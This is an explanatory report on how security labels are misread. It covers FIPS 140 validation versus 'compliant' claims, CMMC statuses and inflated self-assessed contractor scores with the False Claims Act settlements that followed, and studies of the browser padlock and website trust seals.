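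### The USB drives that SySS unlocked

In December 2009 the German security firm SySS published a way to get past the protection of several encrypted USB drives, some of them with FIPS 140-2 certificates. The weakness was outside the module's boundary. IEEE Spectrum quoted SySS's claim that it could recover the data "within seconds", whatever the password.

SySS bypassed the password check without breaking the encryption, which used the AES algorithm with a 256-bit key. Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) explains that the owner typed a password into a program on the host computer. The program checked the password and, if it was right, sent the drive a string of characters that authorised decryption. That string was always the same. SySS wrote a tool that made the program send it regardless of what the user typed.

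NIST responded that, on its initial analysis, the vulnerability appeared to come from the software that authorised decryption, not from the module it had certified. It said it was investigating whether to change the certification process, and it had not revoked the drives' certificates at the time of Nextgov's report. Verbatim, one of the manufacturers, likewise said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* that the problem was in the application on the host system, not in the device hardware. Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates, while Kingston recalled its affected drives. Nextgov lists only SanDisk and Verbatim models as certified, but IEEE Spectrum includes Kingston's.

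NIST's answer is consistent with the boundary, but it doesn't fully explain why the laboratories had not objected to a drive that unlocked when the program sent it a fixed string. Authentication is one of the areas in which the validation programme rates a module. PTTP Systems, which called the use of one password for every drive of a model "a travesty", looked for the explanation in what Level 2 requires. It quoted the standard's demand for evidence of physical tampering, such as seals that an intruder has to break, but someone who sends the right string through the USB port doesn't need to break them.

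Wherever the flaw was, anyone who found a lost drive could read its files. Schneier, in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, summed up the usual reasoning as "This crypto thingy is certified, so it must be secure." IronKey (2010), a competitor, advertised that its drives were validated at Level 3, "a far higher standard" than the Level 2 of the affected products. If NIST was right about the source of the flaw, the module's level mattered little, though IronKey had a point about authentication, for which it said Level 3 has much higher requirements.

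A single level also hides detail. NIST's *Certificate #2280*, the public entry for another USB encryption device, gives an overall rating of Level 2 but Level 3 in five areas, including authentication and physical security. The entry's description places the computer the device connects to outside the cryptographic boundary, so a buyer who read it would know to ask about the software on that computer.

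FutureFive New Zealand's *Kingston gains FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for IronKey USBs* (2026) describes newer drives with a built-in keypad that work independently of the computer's operating system. The user enters the PIN on the drive, so there is no password program on the computer for an attacker to modify.

### Active, historical and revoked certificates

A genuine certificate number may refer to a certificate that no longer supports a new purchase. NIST keeps a validated module on its active list for five years, during which agencies may use it in new systems. NIST then moves it to the historical list, and agencies may keep using it in existing systems. If a module depends on another validated module, it moves to the historical list when the other module's certificate expires, even if its own would not expire for years.

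According to NIST, historical status means that a certificate's documents are more than five years old or predate a rule change, so they may no longer accurately describe how to run the module in its approved mode. It does not mean that anyone has found a flaw. Revocation is much more serious. Agencies must stop using a revoked module, and vendors may not cite its certificate as evidence of compliance.

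The distinction became urgent in September 2026. NIST had scheduled all remaining certificates under FIPS 140-2, the older version of the standard, to become historical after 21 September, and *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported the change that day. Agencies could no longer choose the affected modules for new systems, although the modules were no weaker than before.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026) shows the trouble this caused. The commission certifies voting systems and normally requires an active module. Some manufacturers had begun with an active module that would become historical before testing ended, and they could not resubmit it under the old standard. Because replacing a module is slow and expensive, the commission will consider historical modules case by case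 in systems submitted before 1 January 2027. After that date, it will accept only active modules. It never accepts revoked modules.

Active certificates also differ in how closely the programme reviewed them. In June 2024 the programme began issuing interim certificates, valid for two years, to shorten its queue. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), a notice from a testing laboratory, describes them as having "reduced assurance" because the programme reviewed the submissions less rigorously. Vendors with either kind of certificate may say "FIPS 140-3 validated", so a buyer has to look up the certificate to tell which kind it is.

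### Claims that rest on the queue

Before a module has a certificate, its vendor can still point to an official NIST web page with the module's name on it. NIST publishes two such lists. The first, for implementations under test, had 226 entries on 28 November 2026. NIST describes it as "a marketing service for vendors". To be listed, a vendor must have a contract with an accredited laboratory and must have delivered the module and its documents to that laboratory. NIST has no detailed information about the modules on this list.

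The second list, of modules in process, had 183 entries five days earlier. The laboratory has finished testing these modules and recommended validation. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, reviewers then send comments, the laboratory answers them and may have to test again, and the module receives a certificate number only after a final review. NIST warns that a place on either list does not guarantee validation. Fortinet's FortiGate 7.6 firewall was then at "Pending Resubmission", the stage at which the laboratory deals with a first set of comments.

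Corsec's *New Guidance On FIPS 140-2 Listings* quotes NIST's policy of dropping modules from the first list after 18 months, starting in July 2017. NIST gave efficiency as the reason. In *CMVP Action to Deter Misuse of 'In Process' Status*, a blog post for the cryptography company SafeLogic, Paley (2017) presented the policy as a deterrent to vendors who used pending status without trying to finish validation. The limit no longer seems to apply, at least in that form, because the November 2026 list includes modules that have been on it since March 2024.

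A claim based on a product's place in the validation queue can be well founded and still go beyond the evidence. In October 2025 the testing laboratory Lightship Security (2025) announced that it had submitted version 3.5.4 of OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library, for validation. The announcement said clearly that the programme's review was still to come. But Tim Hudson, president of the OpenSSL Corporation, said that the certificate would "formalise what is already true", namely that version 3.5.4 met the standard, which the review had yet to confirm.

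The certificate came 13 months later. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, notes that OpenSSL lists version 3.5.9 under it. Anyone who installed 3.5.4 because of the announcement would need to check whether the certificate also covers that version. Hudson's confidence was largely justified, but an agency could not have relied on it before the certificate was issued. Vaughan has heard people argue that a new version still under evaluation is "probably fine", and points out that they would have to stop using it at once if it failed.

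### NIST's logo and the penalty for misusing it

NIST owns a logo for validated modules and sets conditions on its use. NIST's *Use of FIPS 140-3 or FIPS 140-2 Logo and Phrases* requires vendors to print a phrase and the certificate number next to the logo. The phrase is "FIPS 140-3 validated" if the module is itself the product and "FIPS 140-3 Inside" if the product contains a module. The certificate must be active or historical. Vendors must first sign a form accepting these terms, and under NIST's *Guidelines for the use of the FIPS 140-2 logo*, a company using someone else's module must submit its own form.

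A vendor with a historical certificate may therefore print "validated" on its packaging, even though federal agencies should not buy that module for a new system. The word is accurate because the module was once validated, but buyers have to check its current status themselves.

NIST's sanctions are mild. It can withdraw permission to use the phrases and logo at its discretion. If somebody reports a company for using the logo without consent, NIST asks the company to stop and, if the company refuses, passes the case to its own lawyers. This procedure deals with the logo, which a vendor who writes only "FIPS compliant" doesn't need. The greater legal risk comes from the laws under which governments prosecute suppliers for false claims.

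Under a separate NIST procedure, an outsider can submit specific technical evidence that a validated module itself does not conform. NIST removes identifying details and sends the evidence to the laboratory that tested the module. If NIST and the laboratory confirm the problem, NIST may take the certificate off the active list, and it also investigates the laboratory's methods. The laboratory already knows the module and can work quickly, but it has an interest in having been right the first time.

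### How a buyer can check

For the VPN appliance, the check against the public register might go as follows.

1. Ask the vendor for the certificate number. Vaughan allows that software relying on its operating system's module may not have a number of its own, but the vendor should then explain exactly how to set up the system.
2. Look up the number in NIST's register. The search shows only active certificates unless the user selects another status, so a number that seems not to exist may be historical or revoked.
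3. Compare the module's version with the one in the appliance. Hurst warns that a manufacturer may have built the library directly into its program. Updating the copy on the host then changes nothing, and the customer needs a new build from the manufacturer.
4. Compare the operating environment on the certificate with the appliance's own. If they differ, ask the vendor which of NIST's rules on moving software it relied on.
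5. Read the caveats and the security policy. Vaughan cites one certificate for BoringCrypto, Google's encryption library, under which there is no assurance of the minimum strength of the keys that the module generates.
6. Get the signed letter that NIST recommends, and compare it with the entry.

The letter's confirmation that the module does all of the product's cryptography is the part most likely to reveal a problem. A vendor who uses the validated module for VPN traffic but a different library for the administrators' web page could not honestly give that confirmation. The product description in the register is weaker evidence, because vendors write it and NIST does not verify it.

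A buyer who has done all this knows which module is in the appliance and that its certificate is current, but not whether the appliance uses the module properly. A Common Criteria evaluation of the VPN functions or an independent test of the appliance could provide some evidence of that.

### Should NIST allow "compliant" at all?

The problem with the term "FIPS compliant" is that its official definition is very hard to guess. Nothing prompts someone reading a data sheet to look for a special meaning, and the vendor has no reason to explain it. Even trade writers use the term inconsistently. ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* identifies a new hardware security module precisely, giving its name, its certificate number and the products that contain it, but then describes a 2021 device from the same company as "FIPS 140-2 compliant". By NIST's definition,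 that device had not been validated, but the writer may have used "compliant" simply as a synonym for "validated".

There is a reasonable case for allowing it. Private organisations may adopt the standard without being subject to the federal rule, and a truthful statement that a product was carefully built to the standard's requirements is useful to them. Validation is also slow. Hurst counts 19 months between the release of OpenSSL 3.5 and its certificate. Only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records he had collected by December 2026 covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two new algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. A vendor who ships those algorithms before validation needs an honest way to describe them. A ban might also achieve little, since sellers could switch to a word that NIST has not defined. Vaughan has already seen many sellers use "FIPS-compatible" to get around the requirement.

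The word "compliant" probably does more harm than good when it appears alone. NIST could keep it but require vendors to write "FIPS 140-3 compliant, not validated". Honest vendors could still make every claim they are entitled to, and buyers could understand the label without having read NIST's definitions. NIST would find it hard to enforce this rule against companies that never ask for its logo, but purchasing departments could require the wording in their tenders now. Claims about the security of AI model weights could also use a few words with fixed meanings.

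## "CMMC ready" and self-reported scores: how an intention is sold as a result

Although NIST defines "FIPS compliant", the rule behind CMMC, the US defense department's scheme for assessing its contractors, does not define "CMMC ready". Contractors, consultants and software companies can all use the phrase, and they mean different things by it. A reader can tell which scheme the seller means, but not which level or computer system the claim covers, or who assessed the system and when.

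A contractor that does more than call itself "ready" and reports a score to the government may still have only its own assessment as evidence. In two cases that the Justice Department settled, the contractors' scores on later assessments were 280 and 246 points lower than the scores they had reported, on a scale from -203 to 110.

### The seven statuses

The rule, Part 170 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, recognises seven statuses.

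| Status | Who assesses | What the contractor has in place |
|---|---|---|
| Final Level 1 (Self) | The contractor | All 15 requirements for basic contract information |
| Conditional Level 2 (Self) | The contractor | At least 88 of 110 points, and a plan for the missing requirements |
| Final Level 2 (Self) | The contractor | All 110 requirements for controlled unclassified information |
| Conditional Level 2 (C3PAO) | A private assessment company | At least 88 of 110 points, and a plan for the missing requirements |
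| Final Level 2 (C3PAO) | A private assessment company | All 110 requirements |
| Conditional Level 3 (DIBCAC) | Government assessors | Final Level 2 (C3PAO), at least 80 per cent of 24 further requirements, and a plan for the rest |
| Final Level 3 (DIBCAC) | Government assessors | Final Level 2 (C3PAO) and all 24 further requirements |

A C3PAO is a "CMMC third-party assessment organization", a private company authorised to assess contractors. DIBCAC, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, is the department's own team. A contractor with a conditional status has 180 days to fill the gaps before the status expires.

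The conditional statuses explain why sources seem to disagree about the pass mark. *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications* (Sekiteri, 2025), an introduction for contractors, gives 88 as the minimum passing score at Level 2. But under the rule, as quoted by The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits the private assessors, every requirement must have a result of "MET". A contractor with 88 points can get only a conditional status, and only if the rule allows it to postpone the requirements it missed.

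"Ready" is not one of the seven statuses. "CMMC Level 2" without the bracketed term is an incomplete status, because a reader can't tell whether anyone outside the company did the assessment. A self-assessed contractor that calls itself "CMMC certified" overstates its position, since only outside assessors issue certificates.

A contractor that holds a CMMC status can describe it in one sentence. San Francisco Circuits' *CMMC Phase II Is Suspended*, a promotional article from a circuit board supplier, reports that the company "achieved final CMMC 2.0 Level 2 status on May 8, 2026" after an independent C3PAO assessment. That gives the level, the result, the date and the kind of assessor. It omits the assessor's name and the boundary of the assessed system, so a customer would still need to ask whether the company will keep the customer's drawings inside that boundary. A hurried buyer might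 also conclude that the boards themselves are secure, but no CMMC status covers the security of a product.

### What sellers mean by "ready"

A contractor that calls itself "CMMC ready" usually means that it expects to pass. That expectation may rest on a mock assessment by an experienced outsider, or on a checklist completed in an afternoon. Even the Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, had trouble judging its own readiness when it had to meet the same 110 requirements. It wrote that its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail" that a mock assessment and then the government's assessment provided. A small machine shop is unlikely to judge itself more accurately.

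The Cyber AB also pointed to a conflict of interest in self-assessment. The IT staff who report gaps to management are often the people management will blame for them.

A consultant who uses the phrase "CMMC ready" is selling the expectation that the client will pass. In ExecutiveBiz's *Aethon Security CEO on Why Contractors Can't Pause CMMC*, Derek Kernus, whose company runs IT services for contractors, said firms like his let small companies achieve compliance "in as few as 30 days". The article gives a starting price of $22,500. Kernus did not use the word "ready", and 30 days may be realistic for a small company that moves its sensitive work into an environment the provider already runs. But he was describing the fastest case, and until someone assesses the result, "compliance" is the provider's opinion of its own work.

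Quotes for the whole job can be much higher. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Lyndon Lattie told a House subcommittee his five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000 for Level 2 preparation, an outside assessor and any fixes needed to pass. The two prices may cover very different work, so both could be accurate. A contractor comparing such offers should ask whether the price includes an assessment and who would perform it.

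Advisers greatly outnumber the companies that can certify contractors (C3PAOs). The Cyber AB counts over 110 C3PAOs and over 2,000 "registered practitioners", who help contractors prepare. Sekiteri explains that neither registered practitioners nor the organisations they work for conduct certification assessments. PubKGroup's *DoD Warns Vendors about Fake Third-Party CMMC Certifiers* reports that when the scheme was new, Stacy Bostjanick, then in charge of CMMC policy at the department, told vendors to be wary of companies falsely claiming that they could get others certified. She said that the accreditation body was considering "cease and desist" letters. Contractors can now quickly check whether a company is an authorised C3PAO in the scheme's public marketplace, but they have no similar way to check a company's promise that they will pass.

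Software companies have the weakest claim to the phrase "CMMC ready", because a product cannot hold a CMMC status. The rule requires the "organization seeking certification" to meet the requirements on its own information systems. Many of these requirements are about what people do, such as reviewing who has access or updating the security plan. A file-sharing service can encrypt files and record who opened them, but the customer still has to read the records.

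The product can still be very useful. The Cyber AB hired an outside provider whose services helped it meet some of the 320 detailed objectives into which the 110 requirements divide, and it shared responsibility with the provider for others. A software vendor could publish a list of the objectives its product supports and what the customer still has to do, which would be more informative than "CMMC ready". Cloud services also have a more informative label, FedRAMP Moderate, which is a US government security baseline. A contractor that keeps controlled unclassified information in the cloud must use a provider that meets this baseline or an equivalent, and buyers can look up whether a service has FedRAMP Moderate authorisation.

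### How a contractor arrives at its score

Since November 2020 contractors that handle controlled unclassified information have had to score themselves against the 110 requirements, which come from the NIST document SP 800-171. They post the result in a government database called the Supplier Performance Risk System, or SPRS. As Sekiteri describes the method, the contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts points for each requirement it has not implemented:

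- five points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of the protected information;
- three points if the gap has a specific and confined effect on security;
- one point if the effect is limited or indirect.

Scores start at 110 and the possible deductions add up to 313 points, so a contractor with nothing in place scores -203. Two of the requirements allow partial credit, and one of them is encryption. A contractor loses five points if it does not encrypt its data at all, and three if it encrypts with a module that is not FIPS validated, which includes a product that is only "FIPS compliant" in NIST's sense. NIST's own rule is stricter and treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as plaintext.

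The score is easy to misread as a percentage. Suppose two contractors have each implemented 88 of the 110 requirements. One scores 88 because its 22 missing requirements are worth one point each, while the other scores 0 because its missing requirements are worth five points each. The weighting makes sense, since the second contractor is in much more danger, but someone who sees only the 0 might think the company had done nothing.

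A posted score may also be low. Prime contractors have to confirm that their subcontractors have a valid score on file, meaning one no more than three years old. The duty to post a score predates the CMMC statuses and had no pass mark, so a subcontractor that truthfully reports a "current SPRS score" could have posted -170.

Contractors have a reason to score themselves generously. Kernus notes that contracting officers consider the scores when they award contracts. A company that honestly posts a low score may lose to one that posts a high score after a careless assessment, and the officer has no easy way to tell which assessment was careless.

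### LOGZONE and MORSECORP

LOGZONE, of Huntsville, Alabama, provided logistics and facilities support to the Navy. DefenseScoop (2026), citing the settlement, reports that the company posted a perfect score of 110 in October 2021 and that government assessors gave it -170 in 2024. By their count, LOGZONE had earned 33 of the 313 available points.

The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*, a press release of 18 June 2026, gives the score of -170 but not the 110. The department alleged that LOGZONE knowingly billed the Navy while failing to implement required controls from May 2021 to March 2025. If that is right, the failures began before the company posted its perfect score and continued for about a year after the government's assessment. The release says that lacking these controls "could lead to significant exploitation of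 the system", which is nearly the wording that defines a five-point gap. It also says that the claims are only allegations and that nobody has determined liability.

MORSECORP, a Cambridge, Massachusetts, company that worked for the Army and the Air Force, admitted the facts in its case. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*, it posted a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was -142. MORSECORP left the 104 posted until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It also admitted using an outside email host without making sure that the host met the FedRAMP Moderate baseline or its equivalent.

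A score of 104 means that a contractor lacks at most six requirements. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the company learned it had implemented only 22 per cent of the 110 requirements, which would leave about 86 missing. It seems unlikely that a serious self-assessment would overlook so many.

In both cases, at least 18 months passed between the posted score and the later one, and a contractor's systems can change a lot in that time. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, MORSECORP posted a replacement score of 57 in June 2023, 199 points higher than the consultant's figure from eleven months earlier. But change over time does not explain MORSECORP's original 104, because the company admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any point from January 2018 to February 2023.

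These cases don't show how often contractors post wrong scores. The Justice Department pursues the contractors it hears about and can build a case against, and those that scored themselves correctly don't appear in press releases. A whistleblower brought the MORSECORP case and received $851,000 of the settlement, while the LOGZONE case followed a government assessment. There are also few cases. *Cybersecurity Compliance Remains a False Claims Act Risk Despite CMMC Phase II*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Donelson, counts nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal year 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) describes LOGZONE's June 2026 settlement as the first publicly reported in fiscal year 2026.

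More cases have followed. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace settled on 3 November 2026 over allegations that included inaccurate assessments. The government did not allege a specific breach in that case, and JD Supra notes no sign that MORSECORP's failings had exposed any protected information. The cases are therefore evidence that a badly wrong score can stay in the database for more than two years, but not that spies or criminals exploited it.

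### The suspension of July 2026

The department had planned to rely less on contractors' own assessments. It put self-assessment requirements for Levels 1 and 2 into new contracts in the first phase of CMMC, from 10 November 2025. In the second phase, from 10 November 2026, it intended to make Level 2 (C3PAO) a condition for winning many contracts that involve controlled unclassified information. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* reports the rule's estimate that these assessments would affect about 76,000 businesses and cost each between $104,670 and $117,768. The total would be roughly $8 billion to $9 billion for one round.

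On 13 July 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the second phase. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced that self-assessments would remain mandatory, that contractors still had to protect the information and meet SP 800-171, and that government assessors would continue to examine selected companies. A task force had 60 days to review the whole scheme. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reports that a companion memo told contracting officers to remove the requirements for Level 2 (C3PAO) and Level 3 (DIBCAC) from solicitations and existing contracts.

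The department asked industry for comments and received over 1,100 responses, totaling more than 10,000 pages. According to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer who had ordered the suspension, said over half of the respondents supported it. This is not a representative poll, because companies that object to a cost are more likely to write in about it.

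An acquisition memo of 3 September confirmed the pause. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the scheme's problems. The pause was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified to the House subcommittee. Soon afterwards, President Trump chose Davies as acting national cyber director. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reported that it was unclear whether she would keep her post at the department.

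According to Baker Donelson, program managers cannot require anything higher than Level 2 (Self) during the pause. A contractor must still meet the same 110 requirements, but its customer usually has only the contractor's word that it does. Contractors also take less risk in claiming to be "CMMC ready", because they no longer face a November deadline by which an outside assessor might prove them wrong.

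Some large contractors may insist on outside assessments anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a summer survey in which 78.2 per cent of respondents were still pursuing certification or already had it from a third party. Only 23.3 per cent of prime contractors said they were relaxing the second-phase requirements for their subcontractors, and 39.5 per cent were still deciding. Redspin, which ran the survey, employs CMMC assessors and benefits if contractors believe their competitors are continuing.

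### Is self-assessment good enough?

The case for self-assessment is mostly about small firms. In the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Davies said that CMMC was creating "prohibitive compliance costs", and Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, said that the pause would keep companies from leaving the defense industry. Lattie's company was quoted a price of nearly $40,000 per employee. A large manufacturer can spread an assessment fee over many contracts, but a five-person supplier may decide that defense work isn't worth the fee.

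Davies also said there were too few assessors to do the work by November. GAO had warned in March that the department had not documented how it would deal with a shortage. The Cyber AB reports that about 2,000 contractors had obtained Level 2 certification since early 2025, under 3 per cent of the 76,000 in the rule's estimate. The requirement applied as contracts came up, so not all 76,000 would have needed a certificate on the first day. The Cyber AB expected enough assessors by the end of 2028, but until then a contractor could have lost work because no assessor was free.

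The argument about cost is weaker than it looks, though, because the suspension leaves the 110 requirements in place and, as the Cyber AB points out, meeting them accounts for most of the expense. An honest contractor therefore saves only the assessor's fee and some preparation. A contractor that posts a good score without doing the work saves much more. The policy helps careless firms more than careful ones, unless the government catches the careless ones often enough to deter the rest.

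The Cyber AB opposes a return to self-assessment, and wrote that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". It has an obvious interest as the scheme's exclusive accreditation body, and it speaks for an industry that invested heavily because the department asked it to. Some of its evidence is also weak. It notes that about 80 per cent of the C3PAOs are small businesses that met the same requirements themselves, but these companies specialise in cybersecurity. A firm that heat-treats metal parts would find the requirements harder to meet, and even some prospective C3PAOs failed.

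Its historical argument is better. According to Sekiteri, the inspector general's 2019 audit, which led to CMMC, found weaknesses even in basic measures such as multi-factor authentication and strong passwords. The audit came before contractors had to post scores, so it isn't direct evidence of whether the scores are accurate, but it shows that a contractual duty alone was not enough.

Davies also objects that CMMC depends too much on assessments at a single point in time. This is a fair criticism of any certificate, but it applies to self-assessments too. The Cyber AB partly agrees with her. Under the present rules, a certified contractor that makes a significant change to its network must pay for a complete new assessment, which discourages improvements. The Cyber AB proposes letting assessors check only what has changed and cutting the minimum team from three certified assessors to two.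 Both changes would make outside verification cheaper while still requiring it.

Clearer labelling of the information might save more. Lattie told the subcommittee that, according to the department's task force, better marking of controlled unclassified information had the greatest potential to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer, said contractors could not reasonably protect information that the government had not clearly identified. If fewer drawings carried unnecessary markings, fewer small suppliers would need Level 2, and the available assessors could concentrate on those that still did.

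Neither side knows how accurate the typical posted score is. The department could find out by having its own assessors examine a random sample of self-assessed contractors and publish the differences between the posted scores and the assessors' scores, without naming the companies. If most contractors were within a few points, self-assessment would probably be good enough for most contracts. If many were off by a hundred points, $110,000 for an outside assessment would look much more reasonable. The "select" government assessments planned for the pause won't show how accurate the typical score is if officials choose companies they already suspect.

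## What studies show about how labels are read and what they predict

Researchers have checked other labels much as the department could check its contractors' scores. Some asked people what a label meant to them, and others tested whether websites or products with the label were any safer. Most participants were ordinary web users, so the results may not fully apply to purchasing departments.

### The browser padlock

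From the 1990s, web browsers displayed a padlock beside the address of some websites. It meant the connection used HTTPS, so nobody on the network between the user and the site could read or alter the traffic. It did not show who ran the site or whether they were honest. The padlock is a much simpler label than "EAL4+" because it covers only one property, and people see it every day.

Most people read too much into the browser padlock. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) surveyed 1,880 American users of Chrome. All three researchers worked for Google, which makes Chrome. Participants picked the padlock's meaning from a list and could choose several answers. The correct answer, that the connection to the website is secure, was chosen by 70 per cent. But 74 per cent chose "the website is secure", and 51 per cent thought it was safe to enter data. Only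 11 per cent chose the correct answer alone. Another 59 per cent combined it with incorrect ones, and 30 per cent did not choose it.

The 11 per cent figure probably exaggerates the confusion a little. Someone who ticks both "the connection is secure" and "the website is secure" may not see much difference between the two phrases, and a list that allows several answers encourages people to tick extra ones. The 30 per cent who missed the correct meaning are better evidence of misunderstanding. Carroll's *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* reports an even lower figure for correct understanding in the UK, where only 5 per cent of adults understood the symbol.

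The Google researchers also ran an experiment before asking participants what the padlock meant. They showed everyone a picture of the same unfamiliar online shop, but randomly varied whether its address bar had a padlock, a neutral icon called the "tune" icon, or no icon. Participants then said whether they would probably place an order and explained how they had judged the shop.

| Icon in the address bar | Would continue, all participants | Those who mentioned the padlock or its absence | Those who did not |
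|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 89% | 63% |
| Tune icon | 53% | 21% | About 63% (calculated from the other figures) |
| None | 50% | 17% | 61% |

Participants who did not mention the padlock were about equally willing to buy in all three versions. Nearly all of the difference in willingness to buy came from the 23 to 44 per cent of each group who mentioned it unprompted. Most of these people would have abandoned a legitimate shop because the padlock was missing. Among participants who mentioned the padlock when it was present, 88 per cent of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75 per cent of those who understood it.

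These answers were about an imaginary purchase. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues acknowledge that people probably think about the padlock more when a survey asks them to judge a site's security than when they are shopping.

They suggest moving the explanation to the panel that opens when a user clicks the icon, where there is room for whole sentences. Participants became more willing to buy after seeing a panel that said the connection was secure, regardless of which icon they had seen first. This result gives the proposal limited support because the researchers measured whether the panel reassured people, not whether it corrected their misunderstanding. Some participants may have read "connection is secure" in the panel and made the same mistake again.

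Google had already tried to improve the symbol. For *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues surveyed 1,329 people about Chrome's indicators, then tested forty icons and seven short phrases on thousands of respondents. Google redesigned the lock in 2016, but five years later its researchers got the 11 per cent result. In May 2023 Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* that it would drop the lock. iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* reported that the tune icon would replace it.

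Google's other reason was that the padlock no longer distinguished good sites from bad ones. When HTTPS was rare, the lock drew attention to sites with extra protection. By 2023, according to the Chromium Blog, nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS and so displayed the lock too. For early 2021, von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 82.7 per cent of phishing attacks used HTTPS. The padlock still correctly indicated that the connection was encrypted, but it gave users almost no help in spotting a fake bank site.

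### Trust seals and a traffic light

Website owners can also buy seals, which are logos from outside companies that vouch for a site's privacy or security. In *Security Education against Phishing*, Kirlappos and Sasse (2012) gave 36 people five minutes to buy festival tickets from one of six websites, only some of which displayed seals. Each participant had £60 and could keep whatever was left after buying the ticket, but anyone who bought from a site the researchers had designated as fraudulent kept nothing. All six sites were copies of legitimate retailers' sites.

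In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said logos had influenced their choice, but none could explain why a logo made a site trustworthy. Six had trusted the "VeriSign Secured" logo because they had seen it on other sites they trusted. One participant reasoned that a site that accepted Visa, MasterCard and American Express must be real. Only two tried clicking on a logo to see whether it led anywhere. The group was small and young but had some web experience, since half had designed a website.

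Such misplaced trust may do harm. Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008) quotes a warning that people who believe in a seal may be less careful and reveal more than they would on a site without one. This is plausible, but the ticket experiment did not test it.

Half of the participants also had a browser tool called Solid, which graded the sites by colour. Green meant a site had passed the tool's checks, yellow meant it had failed some of them, and red meant the tool had classified it as malicious. Grey meant the site had not registered, so the tool had nothing to check. Ten of the 18 people with the tool chose a green site, compared with five of the 18 without it, and none chose the red one. The other eight chose a grey or yellow site although two green ones were available. All eight said the cheaper tickets had tempted them.

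The colours therefore changed some people's behaviour without helping them understand the checks. Those who took the cheaper tickets may have accepted a risk, which is a reasonable way to use a grade.

### Grades or a single pass mark

Governments that label connected devices, such as cameras and baby monitors, have to decide whether to grade them. Singapore's scheme has four levels. In its 2022 criteria for a possible American label, NIST recommended a single mark for products that meet a baseline, with a link or scannable code to the details.

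People mistook the EAL for a ranking, which can't happen with a single mark. But people assume that a pass covers everything they care about, as they did with the padlock. A grade gives shoppers more information, but only if they know what changes from one level to the next. In Singapore, the lower two levels rest on the developer's own declaration, while the upper two also involve a laboratory. The number therefore combines what the product does with who has checked it, and a shopper could easily take it for a simple score.

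NIST's design depends on people following the link. In the ticket experiment, two of 36 participants tried to. Half of the Chrome users who saw a padlock clicked on it, but only after being asked where they would look for more information. The linked details can still be useful to reviewers and retailers, who may pass them on to shoppers.

The Solid experiment doesn't settle the question, because nobody in it saw a pass-or-fail version of the tool. Researchers could test this better by showing two groups the same products, with grades for one group and pass marks for the other, and asking both groups which attacks each product could resist. Asking people which label they prefer, or how much more they would pay for a labelled product, shows only whether the label is persuasive.

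### Do professionals read labels better?

None of these experiments recruited purchasing officers. The nearest evidence comes from people who work with the standards. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, criticise the Common Criteria system as hard for users to navigate, among other faults. They note that a study of 29 people trained in NIST's cryptographic standards and validation programmes recorded many of the same problems. If trained users struggle with the documents, it is fairly sensible for an untrained buyer to rely on the label.

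Some of the specialists who argued over the Windows 2000 certificate on mailing lists confused the level with the requirements. They were self-selected, so their mistakes show only that experts can misread a certificate. Professional buyers can question the vendor and read the Security Target, which a shopper with five minutes cannot do. They therefore probably make fewer mistakes than the Chrome users did, but how many fewer is unknown.

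A researcher could easily test how purchasing staff read the label by giving them two versions of the same tender, one with "EAL4+" and one with the additions written out, and asking what the laboratory had examined in each case.

### When a label carries information

A label that most people misread could still help them if the things that carry it are in fact safer. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derived the condition for this from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A seal should raise a reader's confidence in a site only if

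P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

For a seal to be evidence of trustworthiness, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. The padlock came close to failing this test once both honest and phishing sites used HTTPS. A seal can even become a bad sign if untrustworthy sites are more likely to have it.

Economists call this mechanism adverse selection, which occurs when the people most eager to make a deal are those the other side should most want to avoid. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains more and can get one just as easily if the certifier asks few questions.

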